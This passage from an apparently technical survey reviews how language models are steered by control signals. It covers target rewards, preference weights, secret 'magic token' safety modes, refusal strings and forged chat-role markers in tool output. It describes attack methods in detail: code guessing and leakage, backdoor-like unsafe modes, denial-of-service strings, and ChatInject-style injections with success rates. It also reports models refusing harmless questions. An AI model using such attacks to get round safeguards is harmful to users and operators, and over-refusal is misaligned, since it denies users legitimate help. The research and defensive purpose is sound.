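- N × w × (r_max − r_min) + r_min, if w is less than 1/N

where r_min and r_max are the ends of the allowed range, about −4 and +4. With two qualities, the weight of 0.8 is above one half, so harmlessness gets the maximum, +4. For helpfulness, the target is 2 × 0.2 × 8 − 4 = −0.8, slightly below average. A simple proportional mapping would have asked for +2.4 and −2.4. Yang and colleagues found that their rule gave better combinations of the two qualities, presumably because it does not ask the model to be unhelpful when it could be harmless and moderately helpful at once.

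This rule is meant to keep requests within the observed range, but that range is approximate. To keep a few extreme scores from distorting it, Yang and colleagues replaced the data's true minimum and maximum with those of 50,000 random draws from a normal distribution. Only about one value in 30,000 exceeds +4 in such a distribution, so an ordinary setting already corresponds to a score at the very edge of the data. If the real scores for some quality stop at +2, the mapping itself produces an out-of-range request.

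The rule also limits the result when a weight is too high, but not when it is too low. A weight of 5 gives the same +4 as a weight of 0.8. A weight of −0.5, which the method does not allow for, would give 2 × (−0.5) × 8 − 4 = −12, unless the software checks the weights before they reach the model.

Someone who can write the markers and scores into the prompt can bypass the mapping. Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users may set harmful target rewards, and add that all conditional training methods have this problem. Values within the trained range would be enough. In one example, a user asks for help getting a job as a bank teller under a false identity. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists the forged documents the user will need. With equal weights, it gives ordinary advice on job applications. With all the weight on harmlessness, it responds that it does not understand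 the question.

### Weights in plain English

MAESTRO, a method from October 2026, puts preference weights in the prompt instead of target rewards. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) start the prompt with an ordinary sentence stating the weights, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful," followed by a short description of each quality. They train the model by reinforcement learning, and the reward for each response is the weighted sum of its scores, using the weights in the prompt. Unlike Rewards-in-Context, this training tests whether the model's own responses satisfy the request.

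The method also selects which preference weights to train on. If training samples them from a fixed distribution, some combinations may get too little training, and which combinations are hard depends on the qualities involved. Lee and colleagues compared three distributions and found that the one concentrated on even splits worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humor and helpfulness.

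MAESTRO therefore adjusts the distribution as it trains. Before each update of the model, it samples eight prompts with different weights and scores the responses. It then shifts the distribution towards the weights that the model currently serves worst, and trains on 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution. In symbols, it looks for

max over θ of min over α of E[ w · r ]

where θ stands for the model's parameters, α for the shape of the distribution of weights, w for the weights and r for the scores. The distribution is an adversary only in the mathematical sense. It always produces weights that are zero or more and add up to 100%, so it prepares the model for difficult requests inside the range and gives it no practice with requests outside.

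Within the trained range, MAESTRO performs well. On BeaverTails, a set of mostly harmful questions, its weighted score for harmlessness and helpfulness was 0.76 at the preference weights where it did worst. On the same measure, the best competing method reached 0.41 and Rewards-in-Context 0.02. MAESTRO took 9 GPU hours to train, compared with 20 for Rewards-in-Context on the same hardware. When Lee and colleagues rescored the responses with reward models that had not been used in training, MAESTRO stayed ahead and Rewards-in-Context fell far behind. A target such as +4 is defined on one reward model's scale, and Lee and colleagues think Rewards-in-Context had learned the quirks of particular reward models.

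MAESTRO's lead was largest on the dataset with longer prompts, and Lee and colleagues suggest that a longer prompt reduces the weights' influence on the response. If so, a user could weaken the effect of the operator's weights by writing more, which is a form of cancelling. Lee and colleagues also found that a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness could follow weights for humor and helpfulness when they changed only the opening text. The model had learned to act on stated percentages in general, so a user could steer it by typing percentages into a message, as with SteerLM's scores.

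There is very little evidence on how language models handle out-of-range values. Yang and colleagues' claim about extrapolation rests on one plot for one reward, and Lee and colleagues evaluated only weights that add up to 100%. We can't predict from either result what a model would do with a harmlessness target of 40 or an instruction to be 300% helpful. The robot experiments offer only an analogy. A number in a prompt has its own tokens, as the request does in Decision Transformer, so a language model might be able to ignore an absurd value. It might also read 40.0 as something like 4.0, because the two share most of their characters.

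### The debate over conditioning and reinforcement learning

Researchers on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety, have debated whether conditioning is a safer way to get good performance than reinforcement learning. Supporters argue that a conditioned model reproduces the kind of behavior that went with high scores in the past, while reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores highest, even if that exploits a flaw in the scoring.

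Many methods train an agent to maximise a learned estimate of future reward, and the agent then exploits the errors in that estimate. Chen and colleagues made the related conjecture that Decision Transformer needs no special safeguards against this because it maximises no such estimate. Russo's theorem also supports the argument, since exact success conditioning cannot lower the success rate.

The main objection is that a prompt can request an outcome that nobody has seen before. If past answers scored at most 8, the model has no examples of a 12, so the result of requesting 12 depends on what the model has learned about where high scores come from. It may have learned that more careful work scores higher, or that the highest scores come from fooling the scorer, in which case a request for 12 is a request for more of that. The theorems give no guarantee here, because Brandfonbrener's bound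 contains 1/α, which grows without limit as the requested return becomes rarer, and Russo assumes that the old agent succeeds at least occasionally.

Scorers have flaws of this kind. Lee and colleagues found that models refused harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt, when most of the weight was on harmlessness. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while a different reward model gave them low ones. A conditioned model trained on the first reward model's scores would learn to associate high harmlessness scores with refusals.

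The two methods are also more similar than they first appear, because both reweight responses that the starting model could already write. When developers apply reinforcement learning to language models, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal case, according to Lee and colleagues, this multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(r/β) and then rescales the results, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.2, the value they list for their experiments, one extra point of reward makes a response about 148 times as likely relative to the others. Conditioning instead multiplies each response's probability by its chance of getting the requested score. Both methods become riskier as they put more weight on responses the starting model would almost never write.

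Ordinary reinforcement learning fixes that pressure in the model's parameters by the end of training. If a model takes a target reward, the operator can still adjust the pressure for every request, but so can anyone else who can write to the control channel.

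## Secret codes that switch a model's safety mode

Anyone who has seen one target reward or percentage in a prompt can guess others. Si, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, used control signals meant to be impossible to guess. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to respond to risky questions constructively, without safety limits, or with a refusal, depending on a random string of eight letters and digits in the system prompt. They call these strings magic tokens, although each is ordinary text that a tokenizer would normally split into several tokens.

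The researchers, who work at Qiyuan Tech in Beijing, wanted one model to do the work of three. The public would get the constructive mode. The company's testers would use the unsafe mode to produce harmful text and look for weaknesses. When a separate filter flagged a message as dangerous, the server would insert the code for the refusal mode.

### Three answers to every prompt

Si and colleagues started from the open model Qwen3-8B and had it write three answers to each of about 11,000 English prompts. For a question about making an untraceable weapon, the constructive answer explains that this is illegal, the unsafe answer starts to give instructions, and the refusal only declines. The researchers included a safety policy in their request and stated that the output was for internal security research, which was enough to get unsafe answers despite the model's own safety training. They did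 the same with about 16,500 Chinese prompts, using risk categories from a Chinese regulation, and added ordinary conversations to preserve the model's general skills.

Each answer then became a training example, together with its prompt and the code for its mode. The loss, which training minimises, is the usual one for fine-tuning:

L = −Σ log p(y | x, b)

Here x is the prompt, b is the code and y is the answer that belongs to that code. If a model had learned all three answers to a prompt but ignored the code, it could at best give each answer a probability of one third, for a loss of ln 3, or about 1.1, per example. Using the code can reduce this loss to zero, so training pushes the model to use it.

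This is the same conditional training as with "good" and "bad" labels, except that the labels are secret. Si and colleagues preferred random strings to plain words such as "be safe" for security. The server adds the code to the system prompt, where the user cannot see it, so a user who does not know the code should be unable to turn on the unsafe mode through prompt injection.

### How well the switch works

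Si and colleagues tested the switch on five sets of English prompts, most of them risky, using a model trained only on the English data. They sorted the responses with their own classifier, which agreed with human reviewers on 97.5% of 2,540 samples.

| Code in the system prompt | Constructive answers | Unsafe answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive | 95.8% | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| Unsafe | 31.8% | 67.8% | 0.4% |
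| Refusal | 11.4% | 0.0% | 88.6% |

The unsafe mode looks weaker than it is because one of the test sets, XSTest, contains 250 harmless questions, most of which the model answered normally. On XSTest's 200 harmful questions, 71% of the answers were unsafe, compared with 87% on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

Learning the unsafe answers seems to have improved the constructive mode. The main score gives two points for a constructive answer, one for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer, and is expressed as a percentage of the maximum. A model that Si and colleagues trained only on the constructive answers scored 93.03 in English, while the model trained on all three kinds of answer, with codes, scored 97.55 in constructive mode. Korbak's and Maini's experiments also showed that a model can benefit from bad text if it is marked as bad.

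But a developer can get this benefit without keeping an unsafe mode. Si and colleagues also further trained the model that had been trained on constructive answers, using pairs of answers to teach it to prefer the constructive one to the refusal and the refusal to the unsafe one. This model scored 97.58 and had no codes that an attacker could steal. In Chinese, the model with codes did better, scoring 95.03 against 92.80. The codes' main advantages are therefore a shorter training process and a built-in source of harmful text for testers.

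### Missing and random codes

Si and colleagues tested the codes' security only on another model, which was trained on both languages and also takes a second code for the American or Chinese safety policy. They left out the system prompt or put a random code in it, and measured the effect.

| System prompt | English score | Chinese score |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive code | 97.45 | 95.13 |
| None | 93.97 | 91.51 |
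| Random code | 90.83 | 88.27 |
| Original Qwen3-8B, for comparison | 78.29 | 73.66 |

An attacker who guesses the wrong code still gets a safer model than the original. Si and colleagues conclude that invalid codes fall back to a safe mode inherited from Qwen3-8B. Inheritance can't fully explain this, because the model scores about 12 points higher than Qwen3-8B in English even with a random code.

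A random code lowers the score more than no code does, and the drops are larger on jailbreaks than on average. On one set of English jailbreak prompts, the score fell from 94.30 with the right code to 83.35 with a random one. A random code may do more harm than no code because it looks like a mode code, so the model gives some weight to each mode it has learned. The safety examples always came with a correct code, so the model did not learn from them what to do with a wrong one.

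The score also makes it hard to tell what went wrong. Judging by the figures for the English-only model, the unsafe mode would score about 32 and the refusal mode about 56. The fall from 97.45 to 90.83 could then mean that a tenth of the responses came from the unsafe mode, which would be a security problem, or that about a sixth came from the refusal mode, which would be a nuisance.

### How much protection secrecy gives

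An eight-character code drawn from 26 letters and 10 digits has 36⁸ possible values, or about 2.8 trillion. At a thousand guesses per second, an attacker would need about 45 years on average to guess the right one.

This calculation assumes that the model checks every character of the code, as a login page checks a password. A language model has no such check. Training only required it to tell three strings apart, and the first few characters would be enough for that. If only the first three characters mattered, there would be 46,656 possibilities, and the same attacker could try them all in under a minute. Si and colleagues did not test codes that were nearly right.

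*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) gives a reason to take this seriously. Its experiments used new vocabulary entries as labels for bad behavior, some with trained vectors and others with fixed ones. When the fixed vector was random, replacing the label with an arbitrary ordinary token typically reproduced 45 to 98% of the label's effect on the model's internal activity. For trained vectors, the replacement reproduced 12 to 40%. The paper concludes that the models recognised the untrained labels largely by their form, a system prompt one token long. Si's three codes all have the same form, so their model must have learned something about the characters, but nobody has measured how much.

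A secret code is also more likely to leak than to be guessed. Users often persuade chatbots to recite their system prompts, and an employee or a server log can expose one too. Si and colleagues say that a code needs the same protection as any system prompt, but they did not test whether their model would reveal it. A company can replace a leaked password in seconds, but replacing a leaked code takes more training because the link between the code and the unsafe mode is in the model's parameters. Until that training is done, the operator could filter the code out of users' messages, though this would not catch similar codes if those also work.

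It is also unclear whether a stolen code would work if a user typed it. In training, the codes appeared only in the system prompt, so the model might respond to them only there, or it might respond to them anywhere. An attacker who could also forge a role marker would not need the code to work in a user's message, because it would appear to be in the system prompt.

Someone who has the model's weights can run it with any system prompt and search for strings that trigger the unsafe mode, much as researchers search for ordinary tokens that act like reserved ones. Keeping the code secret does little to stop this attacker. Ordinary safety training doesn't do much either, because anyone with the weights can undo it by fine-tuning, so the unsafe mode mainly saves the attacker the work of fine-tuning.

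Si and colleagues withheld the three-mode model because of its unsafe mode and released a variant, TinyR1-Safety-8B, that replaces that mode with one for general assistance. Switching the variant from constructive to general mode still lowered its share of safe responses from 96.7% to 62.4% across six sets of test prompts. The original Qwen3-8B scored 70.8%.

The design closely resembles a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Si and colleagues reject the comparison, describing their codes as "not covert triggers, but explicit, system-level instructions" for secure environments where someone can audit their use. They also call the switching "stealthy", and the training would be the same for a backdoor: the model learns to give harmful answers when it sees a string that most people do not know. The two differ in whether the people responsible for the model know about the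 string and control it, and they lose that control if the string leaks.

A stolen refusal code would also be useful to an attacker. With that code, the model refused 84% of the 450 XSTest questions, so even if it refused all 200 harmful ones, it must have refused at least 70% of the harmless ones. If the code works outside the system prompt, an attacker could put it in a shared document and stop the model from helping anyone who opens the document.

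### Switches outside the text

Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Transformer*, put the switch inside the network, so no one can type it into the prompt. They inserted a module halfway through the layers of a small model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. The module reads the whole prompt and sets a safety bit to 1 if the prompt seems safe and 0 if it doesn't. The upper layers receive this bit, and the model helps or refuses accordingly.

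Feng and colleagues trained the model in two stages. First, they trained the module to classify 36,000 prompts as safe or unsafe while keeping the rest of the model fixed. Then they paired each of 9,000 harmless prompts with a helpful answer and a refusal, and set the bit to 1 for the answer and 0 for the refusal. As in Si's training, the prompt is the same in both cases, so only the control signal indicates which response to give.

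The switch worked almost perfectly when Feng and colleagues set the bit by hand. The model refused every XSTest question when the bit was 0. With the bit set to 1, it behaved like the original model, answering 95.2% of the harmless questions and refusing 39.0% of the harmful ones. Setting the bit by hand requires access to the model's internals, so an ordinary user cannot forge it.

In normal use, however, the module sets the bit from the prompt, which the user writes, so an attacker has to make a harmful request look safe to the module. Across twelve combinations of harmful questions and jailbreak methods, the average attack success rate was about 2%, compared with 24% for the original model. But in one combination, which added a suffix to questions from a set called AdversarialQA, the attack succeeded 19 to 20% of the time, depending on how the module combined its readings of the prompt's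 tokens. The same attack succeeded 5.8% of the time against an ordinary fine-tuned model without the bit. Feng and colleagues think that these questions differed too much from the module's training data and that the suffix shifted its reading further.

The module that produced the low average also made the model so cautious that it answered only about 32% of XSTest's harmless questions, which are written to resemble harmful ones. For example, it refused to explain how to "kill" a Python process. The model's accuracy on a test of school mathematics also fell from 36.1% to 24.0%, which Feng and colleagues attribute partly to the lack of mathematics in the training data.

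*MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained only the signals and left the model unchanged. Each safety rule is a group of up to nine vectors that the operator's software places before the user's message. These vectors are the same size as those for ordinary tokens but match no entry in the vocabulary, so a user cannot type them. The rules covered addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex, which the model normally discusses but an operator might want to block for children.

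For a request on a blocked topic, training adjusts the vectors until the model gives a fixed refusal. For other requests, the aim is for the model to respond as if the vectors were absent. Peng and colleagues therefore add a penalty for the difference between the model's predictions with and without them:

KL( p(next token | x) ‖ p(next token | z, x) )

where x is the request, z stands for the active vectors, and KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty is zero when the vectors change nothing.

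Peng and colleagues compared the vectors with written descriptions of the blocked topics in the system prompt, using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

| Active rules | Method | Blocked topics refused | Other requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Written rules | 76.7% | 10.2% |
| One | Five vectors per rule | 99.8% | 4.3% |
| Four | Written rules | 44.5% | 13.9% |
| Four | Five vectors per rule | 100.0% | 1.8% |

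The written rules became less reliable as more were added, but the vectors did not. Peng and colleagues had to train the vectors in combination to get this result, because one group tended to dominate the others when each was trained separately.

These vectors are hard to forge, and an attacker who forged them could do little more than trigger refusals, because the method has no unsafe mode to unlock. A child who wants to discuss betting would instead try to get the model to ignore the rule, for instance by presenting the question as part of a story. Peng and colleagues tested only straightforward requests, so the near-perfect refusal rates are weak evidence of how well the vectors would work against someone trying to get round them.

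### Safety rules in plain language

Operators can write new plain-language rules without further training of the model, an advantage that codes and vectors lack. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) proposed training a model to follow a safety configuration, a written description of what it may and may not produce in a particular deployment. A game studio could allow violent scenes, for example, while another operator forbids them. The configuration is not secret, and the paper relies on access control, recommending that only authorised users have direct use of the model and that they change the configuration through a review process.

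Si, Sun and colleagues (2026) also moved to written rules in *Beyond Static Alignment*. They criticise their earlier codes for applying one mode to everything in a deployment. For example, a medical chatbot should discuss how morphine works but refuse to explain how to make fentanyl, and a single code cannot specify both behaviours.

PACT, a new method, has two layers of rules. A global policy, trained into the model, covers the gravest risks, such as child abuse, terrorism and biological weapons. The operator can add further rules in the prompt, stating for each type of risk whether the model should comply, redirect the user to something constructive, or refuse. Before it answers, the model writes out which risk the request falls under and which action applies. It checks the global policy first, and if that policy covers the request, it ignores the operator's rules.

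The operator's rules cannot permit a request that the global policy covers. Si and colleagues taught the model this with training examples in which the prompt contained a rule permitting such a request and the correct response was a refusal. If the training worked, a forged rule would have limited effect, even from an attacker who knew exactly how to write one. The secret codes had no such limit, since the unsafe code removed every restriction at once.

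PACT followed unfamiliar rules fairly well. Si and colleagues wrote 5,361 requests for five types of risk that were absent from the training data, and randomly told the model to comply or redirect. They scored its answers from −1 to 1, rewarding helpful answers within the rules and penalising helpful answers that broke them. PACT scored 0.557, and the best of the other models scored 0.425. Without the step of writing out the risk and the action, PACT's score fell to 0.234.

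The global policy does not always hold, although it is described as "non-overridable." When a request triggered the global policy but the operator's rules allowed it, 99.4% of responses were safe in this test and 83.3% were safe in another test with more realistic deployments, though the second test included few such requests.

Writing out the decision also gives attackers a new target. Si and colleagues list three possible attacks but tested none of them: text that makes the model pick the wrong risk, requests that fall under several conflicting rules, and text that imitates the model's reasoning and supplies a false decision.

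### Switches that anyone may type

Some control signals do not need to be secret because users are allowed to set them. For example, users can type a short command in their messages to turn Qwen3's written reasoning on or off, which makes its answers slower or quicker. This is an attack only when a third party injects the command, and even then the direct harm is small.

A public command that turns reasoning on or off can still interact with a secret safety code. Si's 2025 training data contained each safety example twice, once with reasoning and once with the command that turns reasoning off. All the tests of their own models, including those with missing and random codes, had reasoning turned off. If a user turns reasoning on, there are no published figures for how safe the model is.

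An earlier version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* documented a more troublesome public signal, a string that always triggered a refusal. Anthropic's service for developers can stop a Claude model in the middle of an answer when a separate classifier detects a policy breach, and applications have to handle the interruption. The string let developers test this without writing anything harmful.

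The string also worked in text from other people. The security researcher Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explained that an attacker could put it in a support ticket, a wiki page or a program's log and stop Claude as soon as it read the text. Many applications resend the whole conversation with every new message, so each later request would also fail until someone removed the string. Frichette pointed out that users could also sabotage their own sessions, for instance to escape an automated compliance check.

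At least one person, the blogger Aphyr, has used the string to keep Claude away from his site. He was receiving large amounts of machine-written spam, so he added the string to every page, as he describes in *Blocking Claude*. When he asked Claude about a page, the chat stopped with a notice about safety filters. In his tests, the string worked only when the page marked it as computer code.

According to Frichette, Anthropic had patched the behavior by May 2026, and the string no longer appears in Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. The page still includes the instruction to remove the text that caused a refusal before continuing, because otherwise the refusals will persist. A test setting in a separate field of the request, outside the text that Claude reads, would have worked equally well for developers and given outsiders nothing to inject.

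Removing the string does not prevent forced refusals, because ordinary text can cause them too. *GuardBreaker*, an article by researchers at the security company ESET, describes a malicious script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. The attackers had added a comment asking for help with building a nuclear weapon. The comment did nothing when the script ran. ESET concludes that it was meant to make an AI scanner refuse to continue before reaching the malicious code, but does not report whether any scanner did. ESET advises treating a missing answer from a scanner as a reason for further checks, so that a refusal cannot let a file through.

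## Forged conversation markers in tool output

A forged role marker changes who appears to be speaking, so it can redirect a conversation, while the string that made Claude refuse could only stop one. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's email. One message contains an imitation of the markers that end a tool result and open a new user turn, followed by a request to forward the user's bank statements to an outside address. The whole email is part of the tool result, where the instruction hierarchy gives it no authority. If the model mistakes the imitation markers for real ones, the tool result seems to end partway through the email, and the request seems to come from the user.

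The attacker needs to control only the text of one tool result, and doesn't have to know the system prompt or what the user asked. The attack exploits the model's ranking of sources, as Edelman and colleagues point out, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade the model to ignore that ranking. A model that gives users priority over tools will carry out the forged request because it appears to come from a user.

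### ChatInject

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) measured how much forged markers add to an ordinary prompt injection. The ordinary version was a plain-text instruction that followed a line telling the model to disregard everything else. The forged version kept the same wording but wrapped the opening line in imitation system markers and the instruction in imitation user markers, both in the target model's own format.

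They compared the two versions on six open models with public chat templates. On AgentDojo, where the tests covered office chat, travel booking and banking, the average attack success rate rose from 5.18% to 32.05%. On InjecAgent, it rose from 15.13% to 45.90%.

The effect varied widely between models. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate against gpt-oss-120b rose from 0.3% to 51.4%. On InjecAgent, the rate against Grok-2 rose only from 16.5% to 17.7%. Grok-2's format does little to separate speakers, and Chang and colleagues suggest that forged markers therefore influence it less. But the rate against Grok-2 more than tripled on AgentDojo, from 6.1% to 19.3%, so a format with weak markers does not reliably protect a model.

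Forged markers also let an attacker fake a whole conversation. Jailbreaks often work better over several messages, each of which prepares the model for the next, but an attacker who injects text through an email gets only one message. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a seven-turn dialogue for each attack, in which a user and an assistant discuss the attacker's task as a reasonable part of the job and the assistant agrees to do it. They then put the dialogue into the tool result, with forged markers around every turn.

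| Injected text | InjecAgent | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in plain text | 15.1% | 5.2% |
| Instruction with forged markers | 45.9% | 32.1% |
| Dialogue in plain text | 7.7% | 20.0% |
| Dialogue with forged markers | 52.3% | 39.0% |

The plain dialogue did worse than the plain instruction on InjecAgent but about four times better on AgentDojo, so some of the forged dialogue's success on AgentDojo comes from its story. The forged dialogue was not always the stronger attack. Against Kimi-K2 on AgentDojo, it succeeded 13.9% of the time, compared with 29.3% for the forged instruction.

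A successful injection usually keeps the model from completing the user's own task. Without an attack, the Qwen3 model in these tests completed 81% of the users' tasks on AgentDojo. This fell to 51% when the tool result contained the plain instruction, and to 28% when it contained the forged markers.

Companies do not publish the chat templates of their closed models, so Chang and colleagues tried the formats of open models on them. Formats from related models often worked. The gpt-oss markers raised attack success against GPT-4o on AgentDojo from 6.4% to 40.1%, and Grok-2's markers raised it against Grok-3 from 8.2% to 37.0%. But five of the seven borrowed formats did worse than plain text against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

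### Same characters, different tokens

A forged marker could influence a model through its text, which looks like the model's own format, or through the reserved token the tokenizer may turn it into. The main ChatInject experiments changed both together. In a further test, Chang and colleagues replaced the markers' letters with look-alikes from other alphabets. The attack's success rate on AgentDojo fell from 54.8% to 17.5% for Qwen3 and from 51.4% to 0.3% for gpt-oss, the same rate as the plain instruction. But look-alike letters are different characters, so this test also changed the text and the tokens together.

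Zhan and colleagues ran the models themselves, so they could give each one identical text and change only whether the markers were encoded as reserved or ordinary tokens. They also tested the default behavior of vLLM, a popular program for running open models. All six markers they placed in a tool result reached the model as reserved tokens.

The main experiment tested each model on 800 InjecAgent cases. In half of them, the "direct harm" cases, the attacker wants the model to call a harmful tool, and in the other half the attacker wants to steal data. The injected text imitates the end of the tool result, followed by a new system message containing the attacker's instruction. In at least 97.5% of the successful attacks, the model called only the attacker's tool and dropped the user's task.

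Splitting the markers also makes the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer, depending on the model, and an unusual sequence of tokens can change a model's behavior by itself. Zhan and colleagues therefore added a control that keeps the reserved tokens and instead splits ordinary words at the start of the tool result into smaller pieces. This lengthens the prompt by the same number of tokens without changing the text.

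They define the identity gap as

Δ = success rate with reserved markers at matched length − success rate with split markers

The two prompts have the same characters and the same number of tokens, but only one has reserved tokens as its markers. The control puts the reserved markers at a slight disadvantage, because it splits ordinary words in ways the tokenizer never would. If these splits have any effect, they lower the success rate for the reserved markers and make the gap look smaller than it is.

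### Results for four model families

The models were Qwen3-8B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, GLM-4.5 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Seed-OSS-36B from ByteDance. The table shows the direct-harm results. In the plain-text version, ordinary labels such as "System:" replace the markers.

| Model | Plain text | Reserved markers | Reserved, matched length | Split markers | Identity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
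| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.7% | 58.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 71.5% | 71.1% | 11.1% | 60.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 31.1% | 85.0% | 84.8% | 26.2% | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.4% | 84.8% | 83.4% | 75.3% | 8.1 |

The two reserved versions had similar figures, so the extra tokens made almost no difference. On three of the four families, most of the attack's success depended on the reserved tokens. The data-stealing cases followed the same pattern, with gaps of 39 to 66 percentage points on those three families and no significant gap on Qwen3-8B.

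On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS-36B, markers that were split into ordinary tokens did worse than plain labels. An attacker who could not produce reserved tokens would have done better against these two models without any markers.

Several checks support the main result. Splitting a marker disturbs the text at the marker, whereas the control disturbs ordinary words, typically about 25 tokens earlier. Zhan and colleagues therefore also tested placing the extra tokens directly before or after the markers. Placing them directly after narrowed the gap on Llama-3.1, but it stayed above 40 points. The gaps on Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS-36B were nearly the same when a different program ran the models. Because results vary a little between runs even with random sampling turned off, the researchers ran each comparison three to five times and counted a gap only if it was statistically significant in every run.

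They also changed the forged role from system to user. On Llama-3.1 and Qwen3-8B, this changed the gap by less than 3 points, which suggests that the reserved tokens matter mainly because they signal a new turn, regardless of its role. On GLM-4.5, the gap was 25 points smaller with the user role, because split user markers worked much better than split system markers.

### Why Qwen3-8B differs

On Qwen3-8B, the attack's success depends mostly on the text of the markers. Split markers succeeded 75.3% of the time, 55 percentage points more often than plain labels. Capitalising the first letter of each split marker, which does not change the number of tokens, lowered the success rate by 39 points on this model and by 10 points on the larger Qwen3-32B. It changed the rate by less than 5 points on the other three families.

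Qwen3-8B also seems to recognise the usual way of splitting that text into ordinary tokens, which is one of 90 possible ways for its opening marker. When Zhan and colleagues gave each character its own token, the gap on Qwen3-8B was 54 points, about as large as on the other families with the usual split. Qwen3-8B's training data may have included the markers as ordinary text, for example in documentation about chat formats, where the tokenizer would have split them in the usual way.

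Qwen3-8B's gap also depends on what the attacker writes. When the attacker forged an assistant reply followed by a user message, the attack succeeded about 94% of the time, whether or not the markers were reserved tokens. Another arrangement produced a gap of 19 points. On Llama-3.1, the gap stayed between 55 and 62 points under the same changes.

### Where the authority lies

A reserved token can influence the model only through its vector and its position. To test what the vector contributes, Zhan and colleagues replaced only the vectors at the markers' positions. They tried three replacements: the vector of another reserved token, the vector of the most similar ordinary token, and the average vector of the ordinary tokens that spell out the marker.

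| Vector at each marker's position | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's own | 98.2% | 84.1% |
| Another reserved token's | 96.1% | 86.9% |
| The nearest ordinary token's | 98.4% | 78.2% |
| The average of the marker's ordinary tokens | 58.4% | 76.9% |
| Split markers, for comparison | 39.8% | 78.2% |

On Llama-3.1, the nearest ordinary token's vector restored the attack completely, so a vector similar to the one the model learned for the marker is enough. The average of the vectors for the marker's ordinary tokens recovered only about a third of the difference between split and reserved markers.

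Another reserved token's vector worked almost as well on both models, although the token usually means something quite different. The token used on Llama-3.1 marks a call to a built-in tool, and the one used on Qwen3-8B marks the end of a document. These models may respond to reserved vectors as a general sign of structure and rely on the surrounding text, such as the role word, for the details.

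The Qwen3-8B results are harder to interpret because reserved and split markers differ by only 6 points in this experiment. Neither ordinary vector recovered that difference. The nearest ordinary token's vector is also barely similar to the opening marker's, with a similarity of at most 0.07 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

The experiment explains the attack, but an attacker could not carry it out because it requires replacing vectors inside someone else's server. Attackers can still type ordinary tokens, though, and by searching for close neighbours of the markers they can get round much of the protection that splitting offers.

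### What training adds

Pretraining does little to teach a model to follow role markers, but instruction tuning, the later training on conversations, does. Zhan and colleagues compared three models before and after instruction tuning to see how much it increases the influence of the reserved tokens.

Models without instruction tuning do not end their turns, so counting their tool calls would not give a fair comparison. Instead, the researchers supplied the beginning of a tool call and looked at the model's scores (logits) for the next token. They subtracted the score for the user's tool from the score for the attacker's tool, and measured how much larger this difference was with reserved markers than with split markers at the same length.

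| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.15 | +7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | +0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | +0.33 |

A difference of 0.68 roughly doubles the odds of the attacker's tool relative to the user's. Before instruction tuning, reserved markers had no real effect on the smallest model and favoured the user's tool on the other two. In all three pairs, instruction tuning shifted the scores towards the attacker's tool.

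Zhan and colleagues' explanation is that reserved markers appear in this training only where a turn really begins or ends, so a model can learn to treat their vectors as a signal that a new turn with new instructions has started. Training a model to follow its operator and user would then also teach it to trust a forged marker that arrives as a reserved token.

The direction of the shift is clearer than its size. Seed-OSS-36B had a small positive score after tuning, but its identity gap in attack success was almost 59 points. The researchers began every tool call in Qwen's format, not the one Seed-OSS-36B normally uses, which may have distorted that model's scores.

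### How reasoning helps the attacker

Zhan and colleagues also ran the direct-harm cases with Qwen3-8B's written reasoning turned off. Success with reserved markers rose slightly, but success with split markers fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, widening the gap between the two from 8 points to 50.

With reasoning, Qwen3-8B can apparently infer from the text that a new message is supposed to have begun, and then follow the instruction in it. Reserved tokens make this inference unnecessary. Without reasoning, most of the additional failures were outputs in which the model called no tool, and the share of such outputs rose from 25% to 64% with split markers.

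The same change widened the gap on Qwen3-32B from 18 to 35 points. On GLM-4.5, it changed the gap by only 2 to 4 points, because split markers already had little success there and had little room to fall. In these tests, extra reasoning mostly helped the model understand the forgery's intended meaning rather than notice the forgery.

### A study that found no effect

Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, had already compared reserved and split markers on Qwen3-8B and reached the opposite conclusion. They selected cases where their forged markers succeeded and a plain injection failed. Splitting each marker into single characters lowered the probability that the model would make the attacker's tool call from 100.00% to 99.99%.

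Changing the markers' visible form had much larger effects. When Deng and colleagues replaced the angle brackets with their HTML codes, the probability fell to 46.29%. When they removed the brackets, it fell to 0.05%. They concluded that the attack depends on tag-like syntax and does not need special tokens.

In Zhan's tests, splitting the markers into single characters lowered the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B by 54 points. To explain the disagreement, Zhan and colleagues applied Deng's measure to their own cases. They gave the model the beginning of a tool call and recorded the probability it assigned to each available tool.

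| Model | Reserved markers | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.998% | 99.860% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.52% | 55.72% |

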